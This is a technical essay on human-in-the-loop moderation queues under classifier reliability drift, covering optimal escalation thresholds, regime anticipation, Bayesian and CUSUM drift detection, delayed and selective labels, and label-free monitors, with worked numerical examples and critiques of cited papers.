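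Another approach is to build the switching into the learner. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) models both shared and individual changes in experts' performance as regimes switch, so consulting one expert also updates the estimates for the others. The paper proves that regret per decision shrinks towards zero even against a benchmark that can choose the best action in every round. The proof requires the model's predictions to be accurate enough, so the learner needs a good model of how the regimes switch as well as the cost in each.

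## What must the controller anticipate about regime shifts?

Suppose, as before, that the controller knows every regime in advance and can see which one is current. When it replaces the average cost curve with the current one, it must also account for possible regime shifts, because the shadow price of capacity consists of future costs, and the classifier may be in a different regime by the time they arise. For example, a reviewer who picks up a routine post just before an outage is not available for the first dangerous posts of the outage.

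### The Bellman equation

The Bellman equation weighs the immediate cost of a decision against its later consequences by giving each state of the system a single number. Here the state consists of the number of posts with the team, *q*, and the regime, *θ*. The number *V*(*q*, *θ*) is the total extra cost to expect from starting in that state and not in the system's long-run mix of states, an interpretation that Koole (2006), in *Lecture notes Stochastic Optimization*, derives for any system of this kind. If *g* is the lowest average cost per minute that any policy can achieve, then

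*g* = *h*(*q*) + *λ* E[min{*c*(*S*, *θ*), *f* + *V*(*q* + 1, *θ*) − *V*(*q*, *θ*)}] + *μ*(*q*)[*V*(*q* − 1, *θ*) − *V*(*q*, *θ*)] + Σ *r*(*θ*, *θ*′)[*V*(*q*, *θ*′) − *V*(*q*, *θ*)].

The term *h*(*q*) is the delay cost per minute, which is 0.5*q* in the example. Posts arrive at rate *λ*, ten a minute, each with a random score *S*. For each post, the controller takes the cheaper of two options: automate it at a cost of *c*(*S*, *θ*), or pay the fee *f* and add it to the review queue. Reviewers finish posts at rate *μ*(*q*), which is 1.2 a minute for each busy reviewer, and each completed review shortens the queue by one. The last term covers regime shifts from *θ* to *θ*′, which occur at rate *r*(*θ*, *θ*′) and change the expected future cost but not the queue length.

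Wang and Rachev discount future costs at a rate *α*, so *αV*(*q*, *θ*) replaces *g* on the left-hand side. Their equation also subtracts the rate of leaving the current regime twice, whereas Kumar and colleagues subtract it once in the equivalent equation for their queue. This may be just a notational slip, but a program that followed the printed equation would discount future costs by an extra 5% a minute in the stable regime and 20% a minute in drift, and so underestimate the cost of congestion.

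The escalation rule comes from comparing the two options for an arriving post. The controller should escalate a post with score *s* whenever

*c*(*s*, *θ*) ≥ *f* + Δ(*q*, *θ*), where Δ(*q*, *θ*) = *V*(*q* + 1, *θ*) − *V*(*q*, *θ*).

Δ is the shadow price of capacity, and the right-hand side is the full cost of a review. The future affects the decision only through Δ, so a platform can precompute one threshold for each queue length and regime and look it up when a post arrives.

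The drift-blind version of the example shows how the numbers come out. It has a single cost curve, 60*s*², and no regime term, and its best policy costs about 21.7 a minute. When the team is idle there are no delay costs and no completions, so the equation reduces to

21.7 = 10 × E[min{60*S*², 2 + Δ(0)}].

For the assumed distribution of scores, this holds when the full price is about 2.8. The shadow price of an idle team is therefore about 0.8, and the threshold is 0.21. Putting Δ(0) into the equation for *q* = 1 gives Δ(1), and repeating this step gives Δ for each longer queue.

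| Posts with the team | Shadow price | Full price | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 0.29 |

The earlier rough estimate of 13 for the full price when the team has ten posts was much too high. At a threshold of 0.29, only about 4.4 posts a minute reach the team, rather than the 5.5 assumed in that estimate, so the backlog shrinks about three times as fast.

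### Why the threshold rises with the queue

In the table, the threshold rises because the shadow price rises. For this to hold at every queue length, *V* must be convex in *q*, meaning that each additional post raises *V* by at least as much as the one before.

The usual proof that *V* is convex follows the steps a computer takes to solve the equation. The computer starts with a cost of zero in every state, then finds the lowest expected cost over the next event, the next two events, and so on until the differences between states settle. The method needs events to occur at the same total rate in every state, so it adds dummy events that change nothing, a step known as uniformization. In the example, the highest possible rate is 16.2 events a minute, from ten arrivals, six completions and 0.2 regime shifts. Koole (2010), in *Monotonicity in Markov Reward and Decision Chains*, treats each kind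 of event as a separate operation on the cost function. If every operation keeps convex functions convex, the final *V* is convex too.

Delay costs are convex by assumption, since Wang and Rachev require each waiting post to add at least as much delay cost as the previous one. Regime shifts preserve convexity because they only average convex functions. Arrivals are harder, because the controller takes the lower of two costs. The lower of two convex functions is not always convex, although Wang and Rachev argue that it is. For example, *q*² and (*q* − 2)² are both convex, but the lower of the two is 0, 1 and 0 at *q* = 0, 1 and 2, which rises and then falls.

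The result is still true, and Blok (2011), in *Markov decision processes with unbounded transition rates*, checks it case by case. Fix a post with automation cost *c*, let *v* be a convex function from the previous step, and let

*W*(*q*) = min{*c* + *v*(*q*), *f* + *v*(*q* + 1)}.

Convexity requires 2*W*(*q* + 1) ≤ *W*(*q*) + *W*(*q* + 2). Because *W*(*q* + 1) is a minimum, it can't exceed the cost of either action at that queue length. The proof can therefore replace each of the two copies of *W*(*q* + 1) with the cost of either action, chosen according to the best actions at *q* and *q* + 2.

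| Best action at *q* | Best action at *q* + 2 | Actions used at *q* + 1 | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate | Automate | Automate twice | 2*v*(*q* + 1) ≤ *v*(*q*) + *v*(*q* + 2) |
| Escalate | Escalate | Escalate twice | 2*v*(*q* + 2) ≤ *v*(*q* + 1) + *v*(*q* + 3) |
| Escalate | Automate | One of each | Nothing, since the two sides are equal |
| Automate | Escalate | One of each | *v*(*q* + 1) + *v*(*q* + 2) ≤ *v*(*q*) + *v*(*q* + 3) |

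Each inequality in the last column follows from the convexity of *v*. This works because escalation lengthens the queue by exactly one post, so the two options are the same function shifted by one place. In the counterexample the functions are two places apart, so if a platform could escalate posts only in pairs, its threshold might not rise steadily with the queue.

Completions add a condition that Wang and Rachev's proof leaves out. With one reviewer, a completion turns queues of 0, 1 and 2 posts into queues of 0, 0 and 1, because an empty queue can't get shorter. The resulting values, *v*(0), *v*(0) and *v*(1), are convex only if *v*(1) is at least *v*(0). The proof must therefore show that *V* is convex and that it never decreases as the queue grows. The second part is easy here because an extra post never reduces the team's costs.

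Koole's conditions, which Blok reproduces, also require the completion rate to level off as the queue grows. A team of five reviewers meets this requirement because its rate rises by 1.2 with each post up to the fifth and then stays flat. Calling in extra reviewers once twenty posts are waiting would violate it. When nineteen are waiting, one more post brings in the extra reviewers, so the shadow price of that post could be lower than when eighteen are waiting.

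### When does drift lower the threshold?

Drift affects the escalation rule in two opposing ways. It raises the cost of automating the current post, which is a reason to escalate it. It also makes other posts more dangerous, which raises the shadow price of a reviewer's time and is a reason to automate the current post.

*Queue & AI* (2026) describes the same opposing forces in work where a person checks an AI system's output. The threshold for checking falls when an undetected error costs more or checking becomes more effective, and it rises when congestion makes the checker's time more expensive. Checking adds to the congestion, so the price of the checker's time and the checking rule have to be found together. Wang and Rachev don't include a factor for how effective checking is because they assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers caught only 80% of errors, the cost of automating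 a post would have to be 25% higher to justify a review at the same price.

If drift doubles the cost of automation at every score, the threshold falls only if the full price of a review less than doubles. For example, if the price rises from 4 to 7, the controller should escalate posts that would have cost at least 3.5 to automate in the stable regime. If the price rises to 9, it should escalate only those that would have cost at least 4.5.

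An example small enough to solve by hand shows what this depends on. There is one reviewer and no waiting room, so the controller must automate every task that arrives while the reviewer is busy. On average, one task arrives per unit of time and a review takes one unit. The fee is 2. In the stable regime, half the tasks cost 5 to automate (the cheap tasks) and half cost 10 (the expensive tasks).

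About one task arrives during each review, so the shadow price is the expected saving that the controller gives up on that task. If *P* is the full price, then

Δ = E[max(*c* − *P*, 0)], with *P* = 2 + Δ.

If the regime never changes and the controller escalates both kinds of task, the average saving is 7.5 − *P*. The solution is a shadow price of 2.75 and a full price of 4.75. Even the lower-cost tasks cost 5, which is more than the full price, so the controller should indeed escalate everything it can. In a permanent drift regime with costs of 10 and 20, the shadow price is 6.5 and the full price is 8.5. The full price is 79% higher but the costs have doubled, so the threshold falls.

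The price doesn't quite double because of the review fee. If reviews were free, the full price would go from 3.75 to 7.5, but the threshold wouldn't move, because all tasks would have become twice as dangerous and the same ones should still get the reviewer's time.

High stakes do not favour a large response to drift. Suppose every error in the one-reviewer system costs ten times as much. When drift doubles the costs, the full price rises from 38.5 to 76, but the threshold, measured by what a task would cost in the stable regime, only falls from 38.5 to 38. Wang and Rachev, by contrast, say that the first effect typically dominates in fields such as fraud and healthcare, where a missed error costs far more than a delay.

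Drift can even raise the threshold. Suppose it doubles the cost of the low-cost tasks from 5 to 10 and triples that of the high-cost tasks from 10 to 30. The full price rises from 4.75 to about 11.3, which is more than the low-cost tasks' new cost of 10. The controller should therefore stop escalating those tasks, even though their cost has doubled, to keep the reviewer free for the high-cost ones. Wang and Rachev assume that drift adds more cost at high scores than at low ones, as it does in this example. Their assumption makes a lower threshold less likely here, because most of the added cost falls on tasks that the reviewer would have taken anyway.

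Wang and Rachev prove that drift lowers the threshold, but under a strong condition. The smallest rise in the cost of automation at any score must be at least as large as the biggest rise in the shadow price at any queue length. The one-reviewer system with doubled costs meets this condition, since the smallest rise in cost is 5 and the shadow price rises by 3.75. Their simulated system fails it if drift raises the shadow price at all, because drift adds 50*s*² to the cost, which is zero for a post with a score of zero. The same problem arises whenever the classifier's most certain decisions cost nothing in either regime.

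The proof needs much less than this condition. It uses the rise in cost only at the old threshold, where doubling adds an amount equal to the old full price. For the threshold to rise in the simulated system, an idle team's shadow price would have to go from roughly 0.8 to more than 3.6, if the drift-blind prices above are a fair guide to the stable regime. Drift that lasts five minutes on average seems unlikely to raise it that much. The plotted thresholds are lower in drift, so the advice to escalate more is probably right for this example, although the theorem doesn't establish it.

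### Reacting and anticipating

In the one-reviewer system so far, each regime lasted for ever, so the controller had nothing to anticipate. Now let the system switch between the stable regime and the one with doubled costs at a rate of 0.2 in each direction. Each regime lasts five times as long as a review on average. The shadow prices become

Δ(stable) = E[max(*c* − *P*, 0)] + 0.2 × [Δ(drift) − Δ(stable)]

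Δ(drift) = E[max(*c* − *P*, 0)] + 0.2 × [Δ(stable) − Δ(drift)],

where *c* and *P* are the costs and full price in the regime on the left. The new terms pull the two shadow prices towards each other. The solution is about 3.08 in the stable regime and 6.19 in drift.

The full price in the stable regime is therefore 5.08, up from 4.75, so the controller should now automate the cheap tasks, which cost 5. The price rises because, if the reviewer takes a cheap task, there is a one-in-six chance that drift begins before the review ends, and tasks worth 10 or 20 may then arrive while the reviewer is busy. About 2.46 of the 3.08 shadow price comes from the savings given up on stable tasks, and 0.62 comes from the possibility of drift.

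A controller that only reacted would treat the current regime as permanent, use prices of 4.75 and 8.5, and escalate every task whenever the reviewer was free. A drift-blind controller would do the same, because even cheap tasks cost 7.5 on average, more than its full price of about 6.6. Only a controller that anticipates the switch behaves differently. Its reviewer is busy for 35% of the stable regime instead of 50%, so the reviewer is free 65% of the time when drift begins.

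The anticipating policy lowers cost by only 0.15%, from 6.625 per unit of time when everything is escalated to 6.615. The low-cost tasks were almost worth reviewing, so the controller gains little by not escalating them. The reviewer's spare time also runs out quickly. Averaged over the whole drift regime, the reviewer is busy 49% of the time under the anticipating policy and 50% when everything is escalated.

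### The comparison with an investor

Wang and Rachev compare the controller to a long-term investor. In their analogy, automation is a risky asset whose returns vary, human review is a safe asset with a transaction cost, and spare queue capacity is wealth. In the theory they borrow, an investor who expects worse opportunities ahead hedges by buying more of the safe asset now. Likewise, a controller that expects drift should escalate more tasks to human review before the drift starts.

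In the one-reviewer system, the opposite is true, and a controller that anticipates drift escalates less while the classifier is stable. An investor's bond keeps its value until bad times come, but a review completed today does not help with tomorrow's tasks, and it may still occupy the reviewer when drift begins. The controller therefore hedges by keeping the reviewer free. The theorem that Wang and Rachev link to hedging compares the thresholds in different current regimes, so it does not address anticipation.

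Their practical advice is better than the analogy. They recommend high thresholds in stable periods, so that the team has a short queue when drift begins, and low thresholds during drift. Foresight implies the first recommendation in the one-reviewer system.

However, a team can't save up much capacity this way, because once the queue is empty, further idle time is lost. In the simulated system, the mean queue is about six posts, which is one minute's work for the full team. A team that started a drift period with an empty queue could review about six more posts during it, on top of the roughly 30 it can handle in five minutes.

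### How far ahead to look

The value of anticipating regime shifts depends on how long regimes last compared with reviews. The results below are for the one-reviewer system with equal switching rates in both directions.

| Mean length of a regime, in reviews | Full price, stable | Full price, drift | Cheap tasks in the stable regime | Saving over escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 4.75 | 8.50 | Escalate | None |
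| 10 | 4.92 | 8.33 | Escalate | None |
| 5 | 5.08 | 8.19 | Automate | 0.15% |
| 1 | 5.85 | 7.62 | Automate | 1.6% |
| Close to 0 | 6.86 | 6.86 | Automate | 3.5% |

The best decision on low-cost tasks changes when regimes last about as long as 6.5 reviews. If they last much longer, the controller can treat the current regime as permanent. If they are very short, the regime changes many times during each review, so a reviewer's time is equally valuable in both regimes. The controller must still know the current regime, because the cost of automating the current task depends on it.

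This is an important difference from queues in which only the arrival rate changes. Kumar and colleagues studied a server whose operator can pay to run it faster, with jobs arriving at a rate that follows a Markov chain. They compared the optimal policy with two shortcuts, one that assumes the average arrival rate at all times and one that treats the current rate as permanent. In one set of tests, the arrival rate moved up and down among eight levels from 0.1 to 5.35. The table gives the extra cost of each shortcut.

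| Rate of moving to a neighbouring level | Assuming the average rate | Treating the current rate as permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| 0.50 | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 0.75 | 3.5% | 11.4% |
| 1.00 | 2.7% | 13.9% |

The faster the regimes switch, the more the controller should rely on the average rate rather than the current one. An arrival rate matters only through its effect on future jobs, so rapid changes in it average out. Reliability drift also changes the cost of the task that has just arrived, and this effect never averages out. A platform with fast switching can therefore use one shadow price for both regimes, but it still needs a separate cost curve for each.

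The averaging rule from Budhiraja and colleagues works even in what they call a slow environment, which changes less often than jobs arrive but still many times before a long queue grows or shrinks noticeably. So whether the rule applies depends on how often the environment changes relative to the time a queue takes to change, which for a team with a backlog is longer than a single review.

This kind of foresight would rarely be worth the effort for the real incidents described earlier, which lasted from three hours to 34 days. If a classifier stays stable for 30 days on average and the review queue clears in ten minutes, the chance that drift starts before the queue clears is about 1 in 4,300. The controller should react as soon as drift starts but needn't prepare for it at every moment. A fraud unit whose investigations take two weeks has more reason to prepare, because a case it opens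 today may well still occupy an investigator when the next fault begins.

Preparation is also worthwhile when the platform knows the date of a change, such as a scheduled model update. Suppose that in the one-reviewer system the costs will double at a known time and stay doubled. While the full price is above 5, the shadow price with *u* units of time to go is

Δ(*u*) = 2.67 + 3.83e^(−1.5*u*).

It is 6.5 when the change happens and falls to 3 at *u* = 1.6. At that level, cheap tasks become worth reviewing. The controller should therefore escalate as usual until about 1.6 review lengths before the change, then keep the reviewer free for expensive tasks. With 50-second reviews, that is about 80 seconds before the change. A team with a backlog would have to start earlier, because a post it accepts can delay later ones until the queue clears.

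### When the next regime matters more than the current one

With more than two regimes, the worst one does not always have the highest shadow price. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the arrival rate goes from 0.5 to 1 to 1.25, then directly back to 0.5. With four jobs in the system, the server should work faster at the middle rate than at the highest, because the arrival rate rises after the middle regime and falls after the highest.

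Reliability drift can behave in the same way. Suppose that the one-reviewer system cycles from the stable regime to mild drift, to severe drift, and back to stable, and that each regime lasts as long as a review on average. The cost of automation is 1.8 times its stable level in mild drift and twice its stable level in severe drift. The full price of a review is 7.71 in mild drift and 7.63 in severe drift. A reviewer's time is slightly more valuable in mild drift because severe drift comes next.

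Kumar and colleagues prove that the ordering holds again if the chain is stochastically monotone, meaning that a worse regime now never makes the worst regimes less likely later. Any chain with two regimes meets this condition, as does one that moves only between neighbouring severity levels. Real faults may not meet it, since engineers tend to repair severe faults first. Cloudflare's outage, for example, ended far sooner than the milder problems in Claude Code. A controller with several drift regimes therefore needs to account for how each one usually ends as well as how many errors it causes.

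In *Optimal control of arrivals to multiserver queues in a random environment*, Helm and Waldmann (1984) model admission to a queue when arrivals, service, rewards and costs all depend on a changing environment. Their model is an exception to Wang and Rachev's observation that studies of admission control typically assume a stationary environment and fixed distributions of value and cost. A regime-dependent reward for admitting a customer corresponds to a regime-dependent saving from reviewing a post. The environment is semi-Markov, so it can include the long-tailed outages described earlier.

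## How can the controller tell which regime it is in?

In Wang and Rachev's model, the controller observes the current regime whenever a post arrives. A real platform has only the posts, their scores and, for some posts, a reviewer's label giving the right answer. The controller can use these to form a belief, which is its current probability that the classifier is in the drift regime.

### Updating the belief

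The controller updates its belief in two steps. It first allows for the chance that the regime has switched since the last update. With the example's switching rates, 0.05 a minute into drift and 0.2 a minute out of it, a belief of *b* becomes

*b*′ = 0.2 + (*b* − 0.2)e^(−0.25*t*)

after *t* minutes. Without new labels, the belief returns to 20%, the long-run share of time in drift, and covers half the remaining distance every 2.8 minutes.

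The controller then applies Bayes' rule to each new label, which is easiest using the odds of drift, *b*′/(1 − *b*′). It multiplies these odds by the probability of the result in drift divided by its probability in the stable regime. If the classifier gets 5% of tasks wrong when stable and 10% wrong in drift, an error doubles the odds, and a correct decision multiplies them by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95.

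For example, if the belief is 10% and one minute passes, the first step raises it to 12.2%, or odds of 0.139. If the next label shows an error, the odds double to 0.278 and the belief rises to 21.8%. If it shows a correct decision, the belief falls only to 11.6%. It takes about 13 correct decisions to cancel one error.

The expected cost of automating a post is the average of the two cost curves, weighted by the belief:

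(1 − *b*) × 50*s*² + *b* × 100*s*² = 50(1 + *b*)*s*².

If the full price of a review is 4, the error in the example lowers the escalation threshold from 0.267 to 0.256. A belief of 20% gives 60*s*², so a drift-blind controller behaves like one with a fixed belief.

The weighted average is exact for the post that has just arrived, but not for the shadow price of capacity. Averaging the two shadow prices from the known-regime model assumes that the controller will see every later switch, which it won't. The state is also harder to handle, because it consists of the queue length and a belief that can take any value from 0 to 1. A review now has a second benefit, since its label may improve later decisions.

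### How many labels does detection take?

Evidence builds up slowly in a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test. The controller starts a running total at zero and, after each label, adds the logarithm of the ratio used in Bayes' rule, which is 0.693 for an error and −0.054 for a correct decision. It resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level. Ten errors in a row would just exceed a strict level of ln 1000, about 6.9.

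During drift, the total rises on average by

0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.021

per label. The unit is the nat, and 0.693 nats of evidence doubles the odds. Dividing 6.9 by 0.021 gives roughly 330 labels to detect the drift. This is only an average, with a standard deviation of about 200 labels.

A drift period in the example lasts five minutes on average, during which 50 tasks arrive. Even if the platform could label all 50 immediately, the labels would typically provide about one nat of evidence, enough to raise the controller's estimated probability of drift from 20% to about 41%. When the drift ended, the controller would still estimate that the classifier was probably stable.

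The number of labels depends heavily on the size of the change and on how rare errors are.

| Error rate, stable and drift | Evidence per label, in nats | Labels to reach ln 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 7.5% | 0.0057 | 1,200 |
| 5% and 10% | 0.021 | 330 |
| 5% and 50% | 0.83 | 8 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 0.0019 | 3,600 |

Detecting a rise in the error rate takes almost four times as many labels when the rise is half as large. A small rise can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, while a broken data feed that makes the classifier guess is obvious almost at once.

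Drift is easier to detect in Wang and Rachev's simulated system than in the 5% to 10% case because their classifier errs more often. If every error costs 50, as assumed earlier, posts scoring above 0.30 have an error rate of about 21% in the stable regime and about 41% in drift. Each label on these posts carries about 0.13 nats on average, so 54 labels are enough to detect drift. At a threshold of 0.30, reviewers produce 4.2 labels a minute, so the alarm would take about 13 minutes, which is still more than twice the length of an average drift period.

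Detection is much more practical for the real incidents described earlier, which lasted from three hours to 34 days. A platform that labels ten tasks a minute would collect 330 labels in 33 minutes. One that labels 100 tasks a day would need more than three days, so it would miss a fault like Cloudflare's but detect the longest incident with about nine tenths of it remaining.

### The cost of a false alarm

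The platform could use a lower alarm level. The table shows the effect for a rise from 5% to 10%, with approximate figures for false alarms while the classifier stays stable.

| Alarm level | Labels to detect drift | Labels between false alarms | Time between false alarms at six labels a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 10 | 110 | 500 | 90 minutes |
| ln 50 | 190 | 3,500 | 10 hours |
| ln 1000 | 330 | 75,000 | 9 days |

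Even the lowest level needs twice as many labels as there are tasks in an average drift period of the example.

A false alarm matters because it makes the platform send more posts to reviewers. With a full price of 4, the right thresholds are 0.28 in the stable regime and 0.20 in drift. Switching from the first to the second raises the flow to reviewers from 4.6 posts a minute to 6.6, when they can handle six. An hour-long false alarm would leave a backlog of 33 posts, which would take another 23 minutes to clear. If real drift began during that time, the reviewers would be busy with posts that the classifier could have handled.

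Not counting the backlog, using the drift threshold in a stable period wastes about 2.1 a minute, and using the stable threshold during drift wastes about 3.7. If the platform has only these two settings, it should switch to the drift threshold when the estimated probability of drift exceeds about 37%, where the expected waste is roughly the same under either setting (0.37 × 3.7 ≈ 0.63 × 2.1). Starting from 20%, reaching that point takes only about 40 labels at 0.021 nats each. An alarm level of ln 1000 is therefore far too strict for a small, reversible response like changing the threshold. It makes more sense when an alarm leads a company to withdraw a model or call in extra staff.

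### Labels that arrive late

These calculations assume that every label arrives immediately. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud, where banks wait for disputes and investigations, and at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Almost all the incidents listed earlier would have ended before the first such label arrived.

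Human review gives faster labels, but each item admitted to the review queue delays the labels of those behind it. Lykouris and Weng include this delay in their model of content moderation, in which a post gets a label only if the platform admits it to the queue and a reviewer reaches it. Most earlier work on learning from delayed feedback instead treats the delay as independent of the learner's decisions.

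The older a label is, the weaker its evidence about the current regime. In the example, a label's effect on the belief is multiplied by e^(−0.25*d*) if it arrives *d* minutes after the classifier's decision. With a threshold of 0.30, posts spend about a minute with the team, and the label keeps 78% of its effect. With 30 posts in the queue, the delay is about five minutes, and the label keeps 29%. The error that moved the belief by 9.6 percentage points would then move it by less than three.

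During drift, the controller lowers the threshold, the queue grows, and the labels get older. The controller may therefore detect the classifier's recovery late and keep sending extra posts to a team that is already behind.

### Labels that never arrive

Posts below the escalation threshold get no label, so the labels are selective. Lykouris and Weng show how serious this problem can be using two types of post. A text post is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, while a video is harmful 95% of the time. The platform knows the odds for text but has to learn them for video. Text posts stay in circulation much longer, so reviewing one prevents more harm than reviewing a video.

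Lykouris and Weng first tested a standard learning rule, which estimates the benefit of reviewing each type of post as optimistically as its data allow. Reviewers always work on the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for review speed. Text posts arrive first and their queue stays longer, so with probability at least 1 − 2/*T*, Lykouris and Weng prove, reviewers never reach a video in *T* periods. Without labels, the platform's estimate of the harm from videos stays at zero, so it keeps every video. In their simulation of 100,000 periods, roughly 38,000 videos arrived and reviewers saw none.

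The rule fails because it values a review only for the harm it prevents on that post. Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue for posts whose labels would be useful. A post joins this queue if the queue is empty and the platform can't yet tell whether posts of that type are harmful on average. The queue never holds more than one post, so it uses little capacity. Reviewers take that post first, so its label doesn't wait behind the backlog. In the simulation, the platform soon learned with this rule that videos were harmful.

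They prove that the number of posts entering the label queue is at most a multiple of the logarithm of *T*. This is efficient when the harm from each type is fixed, as they assume. Under drift, the rule has the same weakness as the KL-PBD algorithm described earlier, which may stop checking once it is confident. They leave changing harm distributions to future work. A belief that returns to 20% without new labels would help, because the controller would become uncertain again and could restart the reviews.

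Selective labels can also produce a false alarm. In the simulated system, raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.30 increases the classifier's error rate on reviewed posts from 15% to 21%, even though the classifier hasn't changed, because reviewers stop seeing the easier posts. A platform that raises its threshold on a busy afternoon could mistake this for drift. It can avoid this by comparing each label with the error rate expected at that post's score, instead of tracking one overall rate.

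### Auditing low-score posts

That correction doesn't help with errors on posts that nobody reviews. In the earlier scam example, every scam post scores below 0.1, so labels from a team that reviews only posts scoring above 0.20 would make the classifier look perfectly stable.

Random audits of low-score posts would detect the scam with fairly few labels. In the stable regime, the classifier misclassifies about 0.5% of posts scoring below 0.1, and the scam raises that to about 15%. Each audit then provides about 0.4 nats of evidence, so 18 audits are enough to reach ln 1000. If the platform audits one in ten of these posts, it gets those 18 labels in a little over two hours.

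In normal times, the audits add about 0.11 posts a minute to the reviewers' load, or 2% of their capacity. At a full price of 4 per post, this costs about 0.46 a minute, compared with 10 a minute for the undetected scam. The audits are worth their cost if they prevent about one minute of undetected scam in every 22 minutes of operation. They are harder to justify for detecting a small change in a low error rate. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes 3,600 audits, or about three weeks at this rate.

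Lykouris and Weng object to reserving part of the team for labelling, because a fixed reserve can't adapt to changes in the number of posts and may waste capacity. This objection applies less to a 2% audit than to a large reserve. A platform could also do more audits when reviewers are idle, but it would learn less about busy periods, when a spam attack is likely. Another advantage of random selection over the label queue is that attackers can't work out which posts will escape review.

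Audits and the label queue both treat the reviewers' answers as correct, so a change in the reviewers' standards would look like drift in the classifier.

### Monitors that need no labels

Because labels are slow and expensive to obtain, many organisations also monitor the classifier's inputs and outputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, describes the tradeoff. Tracking error rates measures performance directly but requires labels. Comparing new data with old doesn't require labels, but it may detect changes that have no effect on performance.

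Wang and Rachev recommend alerts of the second kind, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test or the population stability index. The KS test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The stability index is calculated by dividing the data into bins, multiplying the difference between each bin's new and old shares by the logarithm of their ratio, and adding up the results. Solozobov notes that, by a common rule of thumb, an index above 0.2 counts as drift.

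On a busy platform, the KS test can be too sensitive to be useful. At ten posts a minute, a gap of 1.6 percentage points between one day's scores and the previous day's would be statistically significant. Solozobov cites work by Eck and colleagues on deployed supply chain models, where every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

Solozobov also tested what these methods miss, using 1.37 million loans made over 11 years by Lending Club, an American lending company. The test artificially altered the data in three ways. The first changed only the borrowers' features, the second made the same change to the features but also changed the outcomes, and the third changed only the outcomes. Four monitors tracked the scores, the features, and two measures of the classifier's confidence.

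When only the outcomes changed, none of the monitors' readings changed in any period. This was inevitable because the monitors never use outcomes, so the experiment confirms a logical limit but doesn't measure how often it matters. For the same reason, the monitors could not distinguish the change in features alone, which may be harmless, from the change that also affected outcomes, which may require many more reviews.

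The monitors compared every period with the same old data, so ordinary changes over the 11 years had already pushed their combined severity score to its maximum in later periods, before Solozobov added anything. A platform could update the comparison data regularly, but a slow decline would then gradually become part of that data.

Another approach is to compare several models that fit the original data about equally well. If they start to disagree on new data, at least one of them must be wrong. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses this disagreement in a monitor called D3M, and proves that D3M rarely raises false alarms for harmless shifts and reliably detects harmful ones under certain assumptions. In the paper's experiments, the detection rate varied noticeably between independent runs, so D3M needed careful tuning. And if a harmless phrase becomes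 an insult, models trained on the old meaning may all agree on the wrong label.

A hospital study shows how hard it is to interpret an alarm without labels. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitored two commercial AI products that read chest X-rays, using 898 past X-rays at one NHS trust and 564 at another. For each finding, they used the patient's age and sex to estimate how often the product should report it. A CUSUM chart then accumulated evidence that the odds of a report had doubled or halved. They used 5,000 simulated runs to set each alarm level so that a stable product would trigger a false alarm about 5% of the time.

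Most findings stayed stable, but four triggered alarms. One product reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two findings about the aorta less often. The other reported masses in the central chest more often. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some alarms may be due to chance, because they ran many charts without correcting for the number. For example, 80 stable charts with a 5% false alarm rate would produce four alarms on average. Without the true diagnoses, the charts also cannot show whether the products or the patients had changed.

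The study's input monitor flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays (8.7%) as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, medical devices or image artefacts. This is little evidence for or against drift, because the cut-off was set near the 90th percentile of the same data. The input and output data from the second trust were lost because the system kept them for only 30 days. A bank with the same retention period would delete its records before most fraud labels arrived.

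Label-free monitors are most useful for faults in software and data. Cloudflare's classifier gave all traffic the same score, which a check on the scores would catch. In Kopanitsa's hospital study, missing inputs closely tracked the decline in calibration. Neither signal would help detect a change in what counts as a right answer.

The controller can also use a monitor's alarm as evidence in Bayes' rule. If the alarm is on for 80% of drift periods and 10% of stable periods, seeing it on multiplies the odds of drift by eight and raises a belief of 12.2% to about 53%. That is more evidence than 50 labels would typically provide in the 5% to 10% case. However, the platform can estimate the alarm's 80% and 10% rates only from labeled past periods, and they may not apply to a new kind of drift.

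### Inferring the regime while choosing whom to consult

Montreuil and colleagues combine both tasks in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*. Their system forecasts a series of numbers. In each round it can use its own forecast or pay a fee for one from an outside expert. It receives the true value afterwards either way, but receives an expert's forecast only if it consulted that expert.

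The system first fits a model to an archive of true values and every available expert's forecasts. In this model, a hidden regime controls how the series and the experts' errors move. During use, the system updates the regime probabilities in the two steps described above, first allowing for a switch and then checking how well each regime fits the new value and any forecast it bought. It chooses the option with the lowest expected squared error plus fee, averaged over the regimes.

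Montreuil and colleagues tested the system on three temperature series, with four regression models as the experts. Consulting an expert carried a fee only in the Delhi series. For each series, the table compares the system's cost with that of the best of eight other methods.

| Series | System | Best rival | Rounds with a consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi, daily mean | 0.954 | 0.966 | 2% |
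| Jena, every four hours | 2.502 | 2.768 | 100% |
| Melbourne, daily minimum | 2.321 | 2.360 | 100% |

The system also consulted less often as the fee rose. In the Jena test, raising the fee from zero to 0.8 cut consultations from 100% of rounds to 61%, and at 6.4 they stopped. But these results don't show how much the regimes helped, because the rival methods differed from the system in other ways too.

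Montreuil and colleagues generated synthetic series with two regimes, lasting 25 and 20 rounds on average, and two experts, each more accurate in a different regime. They compared the full system with a version that had only one average regime. The full system reduced the cost by 43%, from 0.178 to 0.101, and most of the gain came soon after a switch. On stationary data, the cost was 0.116 for the full system and 0.114 for the single-regime version, so allowing for switches that never happened raised the cost only slightly.

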